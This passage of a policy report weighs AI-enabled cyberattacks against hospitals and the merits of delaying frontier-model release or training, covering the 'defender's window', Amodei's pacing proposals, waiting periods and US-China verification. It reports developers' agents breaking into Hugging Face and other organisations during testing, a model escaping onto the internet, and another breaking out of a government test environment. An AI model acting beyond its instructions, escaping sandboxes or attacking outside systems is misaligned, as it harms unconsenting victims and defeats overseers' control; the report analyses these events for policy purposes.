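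Allied agencies have mostly relied on advice. The Five Eyes intelligence agencies' joint warning of June 22 and AISI's July estimate both put the time left in months. Britain's NCSC has warned of a surge of updates and urged organisations to get basic security right and use AI in their defences. The advice is sound, but a hospital may not have the staff to follow it.

### Whether defenders have a window

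OpenAI argues that defenders have "a narrowing opportunity to use AI to close security gaps before attackers seize them", which it calls the "defender's window". More than 150 organisations joined its call to act. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes that the attack on Hugging Face gave a glimpse of what typical attackers will be able to do in the coming months. OpenAI sells security tools, so it benefits if customers feel they must hurry, but its argument should still be judged on its merits.

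The first of its two claims is that defenders have better models than most attackers. AISI's and Epoch's measurements support this, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. But the lead is an average, and it doesn't apply to a group that steals access to a restricted model or a state that has built its own.

The other claim is that defenders can close the gaps before attackers catch up. Firefox shows that a well-staffed supplier can make a great deal of progress. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further and says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Until now, it says, suppliers could only hope to make exploits too expensive for anyone without a practically unlimited budget. But in Epoch's test, an exploit cost about $1,000 when the fix had not yet reached users, which a small criminal group could easily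 afford.

Attackers were already fast before open-weight models caught up. Exploits came an average of seven days before patches, according to a March 2026 figure from the security company Mandiant, cited by Cybersecurity Dive. The figure probably covers only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't mean that most flaws are exploited this early. But the typical victim of those attacks had no patch to install when they began. AI could help by finding flaws before attackers do, which is the strongest argument for giving suppliers early access.

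OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* proposes a "Defense Factory", an automated operation that continuously finds, checks and repairs flaws. Cloudflare, Google and the payments company Ramp are exploring the same approach. All of them write and run much of their own software, so they can repair a flaw and deploy the new version without waiting for anyone else, which the hospital can't do. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

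A restriction therefore gains useful time for suppliers that have the models and the staff to repair their own code. It gains little for a hospital that hasn't installed available patches, because attackers can already use a free model to turn those patches into exploits. An official who restricts a model should make sure the suppliers of widely used software have it on the first day, and should spend at least as much effort on getting their updates installed. Funding a shared team to test and install updates at 50 small hospitals would probably protect them better than another month of restriction.

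## Deciding whether to hold back release or training

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still have it break into other people's systems during testing, as happened to several leading companies in 2026. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have each paused some of their work, and both now want common rules for when a developer may move on to a more capable model. No government has adopted such rules, and critics disagree about whether they would make anyone safer.

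### When developers' own agents broke into other systems

On July 21 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and said on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. In August Meta said its Muse model had got out onto the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

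OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In late September, the AI evaluator Transluce described agents' attempts to hack a Canadian government website. These resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute them to the company. Government testers had a similar problem with the Chinese model Kimi K3, which broke out of one of UK AISI's test environments.

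The known damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the economic cost was minimal. Anthropic's three victims amount to one for every 47,000 runs it reviewed. But a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see even very rare behaviour several times, and each victim will be someone who never agreed to take part.

Officials mostly responded with information requests and agreements. The European Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, six US companies signed the White House Accord, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these measures required a company to stop training.

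### Four kinds of delay

A developer can delay a model's release, limit its own employees' use of the model, or pause training. The whole industry can also slow down together. Press reports often confuse these measures, which protect against different dangers.

On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet its standard. Such delays may not last long, since AISI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra by December 1.

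Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It is experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of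 text and other data.

Nobody has slowed the whole frontier yet. That would require the leading developers to hold back together, through an agreement or a law.

Reports on Anthropic's announcement show how easily people confuse delaying a model's release with delaying its training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six weeks to the model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly treats the paused releases and the delayed training as separate decisions. Anthropic has set no date for resuming releases, and in January it may only start to train the next model. An official who relied on CyberScoop's account might instead expect a new public model in mid-January.

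### What each delay protects against

The table compares the four kinds of delay with the dangers that officials worry about.

| Delay | Misuse by customers | Unauthorised action by the model | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Keeps the model from attackers, unless someone steals it | Protects customers' systems, but agents still run inside the company | Costs sales, but research can continue |
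| Internal use | Little effect | Reduces the number of agents that can go wrong, or what they can reach | Slows the developer's own research |
| Training | No effect on existing models | No effect on existing models, unless agents act during training | Gives up some of the developer's lead |
| Whole frontier | Gives defenders more time | Gives researchers more time to find the causes | Gives up some of the national lead, unless rivals slow too |

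Delaying a release would not have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed, because they all happened during testing. Better isolation of the test systems would have helped much more. A pause in training or testing would have stopped the agents, but only while it lasted.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of what a release delay can do. OpenAI protected customers such as the hospital by withholding an agent that might go beyond its instructions, but the company's own staff still needed safeguards while they worked on the model.

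Anthropic's six-week training delay affects only the next model. It does nothing to prevent misuse of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which remain in use.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In a September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a goal he calls "pacing the frontier". The essay links to an open letter of the same name. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He does not want to halt training or technical progress.

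He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers now use AI to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

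Some independent evidence supports the first reason. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The botnet forecast is Amodei's own judgement. AISI's Zero Energy results make it somewhat more plausible, though no security team was trying to stop the models.

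Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying them could have revealed little about those dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes another year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A year is almost nine times as long as the delay Anthropic has announced.

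In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
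- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- A further rule would limit how fast the frontier advances.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the law would apply only to frontier companies, and that states could set stricter rules. Unlike the June executive order, these proposals would require testing, including of models that a company uses only internally. Covering internal models matters because several of the summer's incidents happened before a release or outside normal customer use.

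Anthropic has already let in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that companies that have promised evaluators employee-like access are not fully providing it, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law would have to specify which systems, logs and staff the evaluators could access.

### How a waiting period works

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If a developer finished a much more capable model on March 1, the developer could not use it to improve successor models until at least April 30. Staff could use it for safety work as soon as the company approved it for internal use.

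The wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can keep working with the older model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the next improvement takes 120 days with the old model and 60 days with the new one. During a 60-day wait, researchers do half the work with the old model, then finish the rest with the new one in 30 days. The improvement takes 90 days instead of 60, a delay of 30 days. These delays can add up if the rule applies to each new generation.

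Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland assumes the waiting periods apply to every new model.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
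|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Using the same method, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The company's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to better models doesn't stop. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Still, he seems right that a pause's effect depends on which work stops, so an official should ask about that as well as how long the pause lasts.

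### Limits on computing or pauses until safeguards are ready

Amodei describes two ways a government could enforce a slower pace. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research and development, or it could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds until their safeguards improve enough. He is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. An agency such as CAISSI, the renamed US testing centre, would set the thresholds. Amodei does not propose values for them in the essay.

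A computing limit is simpler to apply, because officials can count chips and measure their use without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But it applies equally to careful and careless companies. Like the computing thresholds in existing laws, it would go out of date quickly, and it could hold back safety research unless the law exempted such research.

Rules based on safeguards target the danger more directly, but they depend on tests that are still unreliable. Under Amodei's rule, an agency would have had to decide whether OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 after blocking only the specific universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. Lifland supports giving governments this power but expects disputes over these decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. He thinks that, for now, limits on research computing are the better way to slow down.

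The thresholds also have to be based on the right measure. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

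OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Those gains can matter a lot for hacking, where a model has to plan and correct itself over many hours. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations. But it calculates its figures from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

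The two companies agree that more capable models should have better safeguards, but they differ over who should decide whether a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI proposes an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants binding law because a single company that ignores a voluntary standard could endanger the public. An official can't rely on the agreement OpenAI proposes until it has an independent judge and a penalty.

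### The case against slowing down

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to AP, and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration has asked companies to test their models and control them better, but it has not asked them to slow development.

The main argument against a US slowdown is that it would help China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all US frontier developers stopped for six weeks while China carried on, the United States would lose between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size.

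If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic's actual delay would sacrifice far less than this, but it would also give very little extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive. A slowdown long enough to gain Amodei's extra year or two would use up the whole US lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei proposes combining slower development with controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. These controls might lengthen the lead, but the US would still have to choose between keeping it and using it for safety.

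Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If every developer can recognise a dangerous model and hold it back, officials don't need to interfere with those that have no problem. But that works only if companies are willing to lose sales while their competitors continue. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

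A slowdown also has drawbacks for defenders. If Google had trained Gemini 4 Argon six months later, the flaw that early testers found in hospital software might have stayed open six months longer. This is a stronger argument against slowing training than against restricting a release, because those testers had Argon before the public did.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from people in the AI safety community. The rise suggests that a well-known company can announce a pause of this size without upsetting its investors. It doesn't prove that the delay was a marketing exercise, since share prices move for many reasons and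 the lost sales come later.

### Critics who think pacing is too weak

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to. He thinks a lead of months can't be enough, because researchers need many years to learn how to control AI much more capable than people.

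Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further by proposing a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes as AI that can exceed human capabilities. Trump could veto the bill, just as he could veto mandatory testing. A ban based on general intelligence could also miss models like Mythos Preview, which was already dangerous at hacking in April, although few people would have called it superintelligent.

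CyberScoop reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority if his party won a majority. It has since won one. That makes a compromise on testing or waiting periods more likely than either a ban or no action, though Trump could veto a compromise too.

### Whether better safeguards replace a slowdown

Security work and a slower pace can support each other. Anthropic has used its delay to move dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and plans to move well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has also set up restricted computing systems that make its models' parameters harder to steal. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, though that figure doesn't show how serious they were.

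A slowdown is more useful when models are protected against theft. Suppose a US developer finishes a dangerous model and holds it back for six months to improve its safeguards. If a hostile state steals the parameters in the first month, it can run the model without those safeguards, and the delay gives it five months with a tool that US defenders lack. A developer should therefore secure its models before it relies on withholding them.

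The two can also interfere with each other. Strict limits on who may see a model make it harder to steal, but they also make it harder for embedded evaluators to check what the company is doing. Not running a model at all would prevent it from attacking anyone, but it would also prevent researchers from studying why it misbehaves. Amodei's waiting period avoids this by allowing safety work to continue. Experts who spend the pause tightening classifiers for customers also have less time to work on agents that act without permission.

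A demand for better safeguards can turn into a slowdown. Anthropic, for example, decided that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough and paused its releases until they were. The length of such a pause depends on how hard the problem is. A company that can retrain a classifier in two weeks only has to delay release by that long, and may not have to stop training at all. But a strict rule could hold back the next model for years if nobody knows how to make an agent stay within its instructions.

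The same demand can also replace a slowdown. A developer that judges its own safeguards can announce some improvements, declare them sufficient and continue at the same speed. Anthropic plans to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published a test it must pass. Officials could ask for one now. A test for unauthorised action might require the company to show that, in 100,000 runs on isolated networks, its agents tried to leave the permitted systems fewer than a stated number of times. An outside evaluator would choose the tasks and count the attempts.

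Even a real halt has limited effects if it is short. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 23 percent in six weeks, so a six-week halt across the whole frontier could prevent at most that much growth. Whether the halt is worthwhile depends on how much developers and defenders get done during it. Patients are better off if the hospital's supplier uses the six weeks to repair its records system, but if the developer only postpones a launch and the supplier does nothing, patients will face the same danger slightly later.

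### What China and the United States would have to verify

An agreement between the two countries would need more than a promise to slow down, because each side could gain by cheating. What inspectors would have to check depends on the rule:

- For a limit on computing power, they would need to know how many advanced chips each side has, including chips rented abroad, and what they are used for. A large data centre is hard to hide, but from outside it is hard to tell whether its chips are training a model or answering customers.
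- For a rule based on safeguards, both countries would have to accept the same tests and confirm that the tested model is the one in use.
- For a waiting period, they would have to see how a company uses its models internally, which leaves almost no trace outside the company.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. That could work among US companies. But neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors employee-level access, since a spy with that access could steal the model. An agreement might have to start with things inspectors can check without seeing the model's parameters, such as the number of chips in declared data centres.

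The current talks are much more modest. In September the U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". The Straits Times lists hacking, biological weapons, out-of-control agents, military use and mass surveillance among the shared concerns.

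Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Before the meeting, he had expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would be useful if the two countries ever negotiated a rule based on safeguards.

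None of these reports mentions a limit on training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Amodei wants cooperation on safety and tight controls on chips, but each new restriction gives China another reason to doubt that a slowdown would be fair to it.

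The incident channel could still prevent a crisis without slowing anyone down. If an American company's agents broke into a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether the US government had ordered an attack. Transluce's uncertainty about the Canadian case shows how hard it can be to tell whose agents are responsible. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks what would count as an "incident" and who would answer in each country. The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where their officials could settle both questions even if they can't agree on anything harder.
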